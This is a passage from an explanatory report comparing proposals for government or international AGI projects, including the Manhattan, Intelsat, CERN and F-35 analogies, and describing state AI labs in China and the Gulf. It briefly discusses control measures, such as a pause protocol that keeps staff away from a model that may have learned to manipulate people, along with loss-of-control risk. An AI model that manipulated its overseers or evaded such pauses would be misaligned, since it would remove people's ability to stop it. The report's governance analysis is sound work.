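Supporters can answer that good design would limit the danger. Other companies could adapt and sell the project's models, the law could restrict what the project may do, and outsiders could inspect it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven such features, and the next section covers detailed designs. Aschenbrenner and Belfield both favour including allied countries, which might also restrain the US government. Forethought objects that these limits would be policy choices, which a government can reverse. A company that must sell access to its models to stay in business has a more lasting reason to keep selling it. But a few very large companies would also concentrate power,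 so the harm from merging them depends on how concentrated the industry would otherwise have been.

Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it could concentrate power, but is very uncertain about this conclusion. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. People who think that catastrophe is more likely could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer competing developers.

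Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do think it more likely, yet they also reject a national project. They compare four courses:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
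| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

According to these ratings, moving from private development to a national project would greatly reduce misuse but raise the risks of war and of a lasting harmful regime, and the risk of losing control would stay high. The ratings are the judgement of two authors who favour a halt but concede that it would be difficult to achieve.

### Hidden failures and state capacity

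Secrecy protects a project from criticism as well as from spies. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would force the government to work quickly and without public input. If a safety test failed, the people who knew might have no rival lab, independent researcher or journalist to tell. Companies also hide problems, and the government could give cleared inspectors more access than companies usually allow. But the inspectors would need to be independent of the officials whose careers depended on the project.

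Aschenbrenner shares a separate worry, that the state might not be able to run such a project at all. He is not confident the government would handle the safety decisions competently, but writes that leaving them to start-ups would be worse. His own history of the atomic bomb gives grounds for the worry. After Einstein's warning in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and for much of 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The full-scale effort began only that December.

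One answer is to let existing companies do the technical work under contract, as the Commission suggested and the Energy Department already does with its laboratories. That would keep experienced teams in place. But officials would still need enough expertise to tell when a contractor was wrong, and a contractor with no competitor would be hard to replace. A slow, clumsy project might appeal to people who want AI progress to slow down, but not to those who want to beat China.

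### How well the Manhattan Project fits

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the project's spending peaked at 0.4% of US economic output, which would be about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the annual investment promised for Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI. Government money was essential for the bomb because no company had a commercial reason to build one. Private investors are already willing to spend on AI on a similar scale, so a shortage of money is a weak reason for the state to take over AI development unless costs rise well beyond that level.

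At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom built or ran large plants without knowing what the plants were for. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, an AGI project would depend on a few hundred researchers. It would also need people to build and operate its data centres. The government would have fewer scientists to vet, but each would know much more about the whole project. Many would also bring valuable knowledge from years at private labs, and former colleagues who stayed outside the project would have the same knowledge.

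Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose, though officials briefed seven congressional leaders in 1944, three from the House and four from the Senate. Vice-President Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president. Aschenbrenner slightly overstates the secrecy when he writes that Congress did not know about the project. He would like an AGI project to be less secretive towards Congress, and recommends that the Senate confirm key officials.

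The Manhattan Project, the best-known example of a secret government weapons project, was hidden from most of Congress, but the Soviet Union still learned a great deal about it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the Soviets details of the bomb's design. This counts against the argument that a government AGI project would be more secure. The Manhattan Project also began as a race against Germany, whose own effort turned out to be small. That is a reason to be cautious about acting on the assumption that China is racing to build AGI.

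The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on ownership. In the 1940s the government created a new industry and controlled the nuclear material from the start. Even today, private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one. But AI models already belong to companies, which also employ the people who know how to build them. The government would have to buy, merge or direct those companies, and by 2026 US officials were testing the limits of their legal powers. Progress would also be harder to measure. The first bomb test showed clearly that the weapon worked, whereas experts still disagree about what would count as AGI.

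AI also has civilian users, unlike the atomic bomb. Businesses and individuals use the labs' models every day, and the revenue helps pay for the next ones. A government that took over the labs would have to decide whether to keep those services running, hand them to other companies or close them. Aschenbrenner expects civilian products to follow military work. He cites Boeing, which made the B-29 bomber and later used its experience with military aircraft to build the 707 airliner, but the B-29 had no civilian users while it was being developed.

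## Proposed designs for governing a government or international project

Several writers have proposed designs that might limit the dangers of a government AGI project. Most of these writers expect the United States to host the project or hold the largest share of it. Their designs differ mainly in which other parties could refuse the United States something it wants.

### Brakes inside a US government project

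In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (September 2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government already controls such a project and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. The features draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed, who they were or what she asked them, so readers can't tell which features had wide support.

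| Feature | How it would work | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Staff get a protected route for dissent. | Leaders hearing of a danger too late, or staff keeping quiet for fear of retaliation |
| Pause protocols | Junior staff and the president can both halt training. | A dangerous run continuing because nobody present has the authority to stop it |
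| Board oversight | Technical experts with powers from Congress approve each major step. | Leaders in a hurry judging safety for themselves |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that staff follow the safety rules and that the rules work. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe. | Safeguards that only appear to work, and risk estimates bent to suit a decision |
| Geopolitics division | A separate body tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including theft of the model and a coup from inside the project. | Racing against a rival who isn't close, or improvising in an emergency |
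| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. | Being unable to slow down because neither side could trust a deal |
| Automated research plan | The board approves limits on what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up the work. | Research moving faster than people can supervise it |

To trigger the pause, a worker who suspects extreme and imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who halts the training run. While on duty, that colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The worker then justifies the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president can also order a halt, but only the board can decide whether training resumes, so it would be much easier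 to stop a run than to restart one.

Even without an alarm, the board would have to approve progress at set checkpoints: before and after pre-training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a particular use. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

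Hastings-Woodhouse models the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department can reject the nuclear board's recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding. They would cover only technical safety, so the board could block the use of an unreliable model but could not object to a reliable one because of how the government planned to use it. She admits that the line between technical safety and intended use is blurred.

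Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, if followed strictly, would stop the project. She accepts this and concludes that pauses are probably necessary, which is why her design includes preparations for a treaty with China. Her position is consistent, but a government that started the project to win a race would have a strong reason to loosen the rules at the first long pause. An act of Congress would make this harder but not impossible, since the president would choose the board's members and Congress could amend the act. She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside the paper's scope.

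### Allies with a voice but no vote

Belfield would add outside pressure by bringing in allied governments and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, a private contractor does the main work, and allies join in one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays and affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and when it gets the aircraft.

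For AI, the participating governments, large technology companies and institutional investors would share the cost of a computing centre, probably in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. They would begin with a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger centre and a new model. Members could use each model remotely, or the project could send copies to licensed companies and public agencies in their countries. An international AI agency, which Belfield proposes separately, could check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes.

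Belfield would give the project priority access to the most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually exclusive access, rather than ban other frontier models. Companies could buy the chips once the project had moved on to the next generation. This could have nearly the same effect as a ban, because a company restricted to older chips would struggle to train a frontier model.

He considers several voting systems, including unanimity, one vote per state, and votes partly based on funding. He thinks the United States would be unlikely to accept any of them because they all risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to notify or consult its partners and then make the decision itself. Partners could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections afterwards, and leave if they were unhappy.

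How much this would restrain Washington depends on whether allies could realistically leave. Belfield argues that they could, because they make essential chips and chipmaking equipment and could use them in a rival project. But he concedes that this would be very much their second choice, and that the East Asian chipmaking countries depend on the United States for defence against China. Allies' leverage would also shrink with time, because withholding chips can delay the project's next model but doesn't remove the models it has already trained.

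Belfield admits that his design could cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. He responds that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, and that Congress and the courts would have to supervise the partnership. He ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities, placing it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility.

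### Votes in proportion to investment

Allies had real votes in Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it under interim agreements in 1964. Members put in capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT, a private company created by the US government, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

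Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days on certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

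The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40% and gradually took the management of the system away from COMSAT. Intelsat had already achieved its main aim by 1969, when it covered every inhabited continent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to AI. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it and also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Forethought had earlier leaned against centralisation, but MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. He worries that such a project might be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

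The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China and Taiwan could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The project would hire one or more existing labs to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He wants the project to have a big enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

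The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The last 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main text also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but his draft treaty omits this condition. The draft also doesn't specify how to count non-voting shares. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, which would be enough to make major decisions alone under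 the draft treaty.

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP outside the project unless the project gave permission and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That limit is about 700 million GPU-hours on the hypothetical processor used earlier. Non-members that respected the limit could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

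Other safeguards are meant to constrain the United States itself. Half of the computing centres would be outside the country, and every founding government would have access to emergency shutdown controls. If technically possible, the project would encrypt each model and split the key among the founding governments, so that two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. MacAskill does not settle whether one government could shut down a centre by itself.

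He compares the project with three alternatives:

| Compared with | Advantages of MacAskill's project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, more legitimacy, pooled resources and probably a formal agreement to share benefits | More bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing and better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
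| A global project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimacy and a smaller chance of including China |

One objection is that the leading country has little reason to share control. MacAskill replies that allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. He adds that the United States would give up little because it would still control most decisions. But keeping that much control in American hands would limit the other members' ability to prevent one country from dominating, which is one of the project's main purposes.

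Intelsat also had advantages that an AI project would lack. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, whereas one general-purpose AI model can serve both businesses and armies. Foreign countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, so the United States needed their consent. Europe could not build a rival system at the time, whereas several companies and China already have strong AI models. A thief can also copy a model, but not a satellite in orbit. Forethought argues that such differences don't undermine the comparison, partly because the United States needs its allies' resources more for AI than it did for satellites.

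The promise to renegotiate would also be weaker. MacAskill's draft delays the permanent terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The United States could control most decisions about the world's most powerful technology for five years before anyone asked it to accept a smaller share.

### One vote per country, with or without a ban

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives its members more equal power. Each has one vote on its governing council, and most decisions need only a simple majority, although members usually seek consensus. Members contribute in proportion to their national income, but paying more doesn't give a country extra votes. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

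Several proposals known as "CERN for AI" would have governments jointly own, fund and run an AI laboratory. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) considers both a version limited to Western allies and a global one. The planned European Future AI Initiative is related because several states would own it. CERN's rules do not automatically apply to any of these projects.

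The CERN model is appealing because particle accelerators became too expensive for individual universities and then for small countries, and the same is happening to frontier AI. Belfield also likes the way CERN grew, with a separate decision to pay for each larger machine.

But CERN has little to hide, and no company was competing with it to find the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory would have secrets that foreign intelligence services wanted, and publishing its results would reveal them. Supporters could limit membership to allies, but Bostrom thinks protecting the work could be daunting even then. He also doubts that an international laboratory could develop models as fast as companies do. Belfield concludes that a joint US-China project would be neither feasible nor desirable.

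A shared laboratory, or CERN for AI, would add another developer without stopping companies or governments from building their own models. MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would be the only developer of advanced AI and would ban all others, but would still allow narrow systems built for particular tasks. The consortium would be highly secure and distribute the benefits fairly among its members.

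A ban works only if every country capable of building advanced AI joins it or can be made to comply. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcement, and offer MAGIC as a positive vision of where the world might end up. This is a reasonable way to describe a goal, but it doesn't explain how to get all of those countries to join or comply.

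### Shareholders instead of governments

Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model, in which one or more private companies would build AGI and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but he describes the case of a single American company, AGI Corp, in the most detail.

Private investors would supply most or all of the money. The US government would regulate the company and could block an unsafe product or stop the development of more advanced models. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign owners to sell. A single foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20%.

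Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to nearly 1 when one person has everything. If the 4.2% living in the United States shared control equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that ownership of the world's shares has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

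This comparison covers ownership but not necessarily control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class, partly for founders, carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special and the rest were ordinary, the owners of the special shares would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting power should ideally be spread widely too, but his fairness argument depends on that happening.

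His argument about incentives is stronger. Courts have long protected property, whereas a new international body's rules would be untested. If influential people in many countries owned part of AGI Corp, they would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. Foreign rivals could also profit from its success, which might make them less desperate to beat or sabotage it. The company would also be partly independent of the government, so neither would have complete control.

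The US government might still break its promises once AGI became valuable enough. Bostrom admits that an AGI company could be easier to seize than a defence contractor, since it would employ few people and might be blamed for putting many others out of work. He suggests keeping some computing centres abroad, writing the promises into treaties and perhaps letting a group of foreign governments shut down the American centres if the US broke them. He also argues that his plan should be compared with other realistic plans, under which foreigners would have even less protection. That is true of a purely national project, but it is less clear for MacAskill's proposed project, in which foreign governments would have formal votes on major decisions.

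### The designs side by side

| Design | Who owns and funds it | Who decides | Who may use the model | Who can stop a training run | What holds participants to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features | US government control; funding not set out | The board on safety, the government on strategy | The project's staff, then whoever the government chooses | Technical staff, the board or the president | An act of Congress and internal audit |
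| Belfield's allied partnership | Allied governments and companies share the cost | The United States, after consulting partners | Members, by remote access or licensed copies | The United States | Access to chips, and the threat of leaving |
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | Member countries and private investors | Countries, by weighted vote | Members and countries that follow the rules | The project; founders have emergency controls | Trade penalties, divided control of the model |
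| CERN for AI, if it copied CERN | Member governments | One vote per country | Potentially everyone, through publication | The governing council | The founding treaty |
| MAGIC | Member governments | The members collectively | Members share the benefits | The consortium | A ban on rival projects |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders | Directors and shareholders, within US regulation | Customers, subject to export controls | The company or the US government | Property law, treaties and foreign-held assets |

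### A request for early military access

Suppose Britain's defence ministry wants to use a newly trained model for military planning three months before anyone else. Under three of the designs, Britain would ultimately need the US government's permission, while the US military could get the same access without asking any foreign government.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, Britain would have no formal standing and would have to ask the US government as a favour. If the request came from the Pentagon, the board would decide whether the model was safe enough for that use, and the president and other officials would decide whether the use itself was wise. Staff could dissent, an inspector general could investigate and Congress could ask questions, but other countries could only protest.

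Belfield's partnership would give Britain a better claim to early access if it had joined in a high tier, but Washington would still decide. France or Japan, for example, might object that early access gave Britain an unfair advantage, and could threaten to stop paying for the next model. They could do the same if the Pentagon asked for early access, but the United States would already expect first access under this arrangement.

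Under Bostrom's model, Britain would be a customer and perhaps a shareholder. AGI Corp could refuse the sale or restrict what the ministry did with the model, and the US government could block the export. AGI Corp would find it harder to refuse the Pentagon, because the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first. Other countries could use their shareholder votes, complain to Washington or regulate the company's products at home. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a wider mission, they might also sue it for neglecting that mission. The emergency shutdown would help little, since it is meant to protect investors' property, and selling to one army first would not necessarily violate investors' rights.

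MacAskill's project would give the other members the clearest power to refuse. Deploying a new model is a major decision, so under his main text Britain would need the support of six founders, including itself, and two-thirds of the votes, which it could not reach without the United States. The Pentagon would need five other founders to agree. Any four founders could block either request, and if the means of unlocking the model were divided as he suggests, they could also refuse to help unlock it. But the draft treaty has no specific rule on military use, so once the project had deployed the model generally, the United States could argue that giving an army extra access was an ordinary decision, which it could approve alone.

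A CERN for AI with CERN's rule against military work would reject the request, whoever made it, unless its members changed the founding treaty. But if the laboratory published the model, as CERN publishes its results, every army in the world could use it. MAGIC would keep the model secret, and its commitment to fair distribution would count against giving one member a three-month lead. MAGIC's members would have to decide among themselves, and a country that lost the argument could not legally build its own model.

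## State laboratories and state-owned developers in China and the Gulf

Most proposed designs assume the United States would host the project. Governments in China and the Gulf already own or fund laboratories and companies that train general-purpose models, although none of these has replaced local private developers.

### What China's state laboratories build

The Wu Dao 2.0 model made the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence the best known of China's state laboratories in 2021. By 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory was building more ambitious language models, while the Beijing academy had turned towards images, video and robots.

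| Laboratory | Main public backers | Leaders | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded 2020 | Shanghai city government | Zhou Bowen, director since 2024 | Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview, for science and general use |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded 2018 | Beijing city government, Ministry of Science and Technology | Huang Tiejun, chairman; Wang Zhongyuan, president | Emu3.5, for text, images and video; RoboBrain, for robots |
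| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen, founded 2018 | Central, provincial and city governments | Gao Wen, founding director | Pengcheng Mind (2023), a language model trained on Huawei chips |

The founding governments presumably make the final decision on who leads these laboratories, but the laboratories publish little about the selection process. They are therefore hard to classify as state-run or institution-run.

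The Shanghai laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026 and called it the largest open science model in the world, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them at a time. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's paper on the model, claims that it is skilled at more than 100 specialised tasks in fields such as chemistry and earth sciences.

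A smaller successor followed in August. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 397 billion parameters that can read scientific papers, forecast numerical data and work through long tasks with software tools. The team trained one copy to reason and another to carry out tasks over many steps as an agent, then trained a single model to imitate both.

The laboratory's own tests put the result close to private Chinese models:

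| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 69.9 | 46.6 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 67.4 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 61.6 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Repeating published research (ResearchClawBench) | 18.4 | 13.7 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
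| Generating crystal structures (MP20) | 67.9 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 15.6 |

The Shanghai model beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight of the nine general and agentic text benchmarks for which the paper gives DeepSeek's scores, but it beat GLM-5.2 on only two of the nine. Its huge lead on crystal structures is weak evidence of general ability, because the laboratory trained the model for such tasks and used an internal test set. If the general scores are accurate, the model probably meets the twelve-month test for a frontier model, because on several benchmarks it scores close to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both came out in 2026.

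The Shanghai paper compares its model with earlier versions of Moonshot AI's and Alibaba's models, which makes its results look better than a comparison with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time, and Alibaba followed on 3 August with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, as Anews' *Alibaba unveils largest, most capable AI model Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) reported.

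The laboratory also seems to depend on a private company's base model. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the download page for a 35-billion-parameter version, states that the developers continued training from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The paper doesn't clearly name a base for the larger version, but that version also began with "continual pre-training" and has exactly as many parameters as the largest Qwen3.5 model in the comparison. If Alibaba did the expensive first stage of training, the state laboratory has shown that it can specialise a near-frontier model, which is much easier than building one.

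Some evidence of Intern-S2's ability goes beyond the laboratory's own benchmarks. In October 2026 a team led by the mathematician Xu Disheng announced a proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a problem about chaotic systems open for more than 30 years. Global Times' *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem* reports that Intern-S2 reviewed the literature, broke the problem into parts and explored many lines of proof at once, while the researchers decided which lines to follow. Two teams at Peking University formally verified the proof, which is good evidence that it is correct. The model's contribution is harder to judge, because the account comes from the laboratory through a state newspaper.

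### Whether China has a centralised AGI project

The claim that the Chinese government wants AGI has much better support than the claim that it has put the work under a single project. People who argue about a Chinese AGI project often conflate the two.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the strongest case that China has a state AGI effort. Johnson describes AGI as a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralised system for planning technology. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. He argues that success would let the Party shape how AGI systems behave at home and abroad.

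Official plans suggest that China aims to build AGI. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reads the country's 2017 AI plan as announcing that intention. It also examines Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 and finds a significant body of work on technologies that might lead to AGI, although most of the papers dealt with routine applications. The Chinese term in the 2017 plan can also mean "general-purpose AI", and ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* considers that a safe reading of the plan. The new Five-Year Plan is less ambiguous because it lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models.

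A plan can name a goal without assigning anyone to reach it, and ChinaTalk describes the Chinese pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement, quite unlike a Manhattan Project. It also finds that many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to need experience of the physical world. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* reports national and local support for embodied AI through large innovation centres, which spread the work across several coastal cities and provinces.

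The Chinese state could centralise AI development. According to the Cairo Review, its means of doing so include Party channels, the registration of models, data rules, public procurement and the allocation of computing power, and the latest Five-Year Plan provides for national monitoring and dispatch of computing. In October 2026 Beijing also set up a state company, National Data Group, to pool data from different industries and regions. Deputy prime minister Ding Xuexiang presented it as a way to strengthen Chinese AI, but the government had not disclosed how developers would get access, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com. With this much control over data and chips, Beijing could assemble a central project faster than Washington could, but nobody has shown that it has directed most of either to one laboratory.

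State funding, Party organisations and travel limits are also ambiguous evidence of a central AGI project. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), set up in January 2025, can invest in many companies. Party rules call for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, so finding one in an AI company is little evidence of such a project. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Those reports suggest that the state regards AI researchers as strategic assets, but it could have the same reason to protect the secrets of many competing companies as those of one central project.

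Chinese officials mostly talk about using AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a leadership intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms it can monitor and steer. Party and government guidelines issued in October 2026 follow that pattern, promoting AI in manufacturing and consumer products alongside warning and emergency-response systems (VOA, *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*). The guidelines also discourage "duplicative" investment. Officials could eventually use that wording to justify merging laboratories, but the guidelines leave the details to individual agencies.

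Official interest in more advanced AI grew late in the year. On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no comparably authoritative outlet had used such strong language about the danger. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. Still, the article weakens the older claim that Chinese officials don't think about superintelligence.

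The best evidence against a centralised project is that developers are still competing. Moonshot and Alibaba released their largest models within weeks of each other, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The state's own efforts are divided too. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched version 2.0 of its ScienceOne Omni model in July 2026 (People's Daily Online, *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model*, 2026), five months after the Shanghai laboratory released its own science model. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which fits this arrangement better than "Manhattan Project".

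The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing puts long-term development first. The magazine found no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-style project, and notes that a law passed in April 2025 promised private companies stronger protection. The Cairo Review adds that Beijing has reason not to take over private laboratories, because a takeover might drive away the engineers and slow the product development that make them useful. It expects Beijing to tighten licensing and control access to computing before formally seizing any laboratory, even in a crisis.

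| Evidence | That Beijing wants AGI | That one centralised project exists |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately | Strong | Weak |
| Public institutes work on AGI | Strong | Weak evidence against, since there are several |
| National AI fund | Weak | Weak |
| State power over computing and data | Weak | Weak, unless one laboratory gets most of it |
| Party organisations in companies | Almost none | Almost none |
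| Travel limits on researchers | Weak | Weak |
| Officials' emphasis on everyday use | Moderate evidence against | Moderate evidence against |
| Private companies still compete at the top | Almost none | Strong evidence against |

A secret project remains possible, but one large enough to absorb the country's leading developers would need their researchers and a great many chips, and outsiders would notice the absence of both. Competing companies would lose senior staff, or their new models would stop improving. A small secret team could escape notice, but it would not be a centralised project in the sense used here.

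Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. Her warning applies to Johnson's evidence, most of which concerns the Party's intentions. Judging from public information, the Chinese state probably supports work towards AGI at many organisations, with no central project.

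### State ownership in the Gulf

Ownership is easier to trace in the Gulf. The state-run Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which built Falcon, belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Since Falcon-180B, TII has moved towards smaller models. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had up to 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had up to 34 billion. Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model from January 2026, has 7 billion. Such models can run on modest hardware inside a company or ministry, which suits a policy of sovereign AI, but they do not compete with the largest commercial models.

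Abu Dhabi also founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019. Its president is the machine-learning researcher Eric Xing, and its board is chaired by Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the emirate's sovereign fund Mubadala. The university is formally institution-run, but people close to the government lead its board.

In September 2025 MBZUAI released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and claimed that it rivalled much larger systems. Like the smaller Shanghai model, it was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich challenged the claim. They found that some of the test problems were also in the training data, and that the developers had let K2 Think choose the best of three answers while rivals got one attempt. MBZUAI then trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2, which ended its reliance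 on Alibaba's base model. K2-V2 was released that December and was well short of the frontier, scoring 46 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index when the leading model scored 73.

Saudi Arabia chose to develop AI through a company, HUMAIN, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and HUMAIN, so the owner and the final decision-maker are in effect the same person. In October 2025 the fund agreed in principle to let Aramco, the state oil company, buy a minority stake. HUMAIN's language model, ALLaM, began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, and a 34-billion-parameter version runs the company's Arabic chatbot. The main independent evidence on the model is a small test from August 2025, in which the researcher Omer Nacar put 23 prompts to the chatbot five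 times each and had other AI models mark the answers. The answers were mostly good, but the test is too small to show how ALLaM compares with frontier models.

HUMAIN's larger business is data centres, and it depends on the United States for the chips in them. The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2023. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to HUMAIN, and the same number to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that works closely with MBZUAI. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions.

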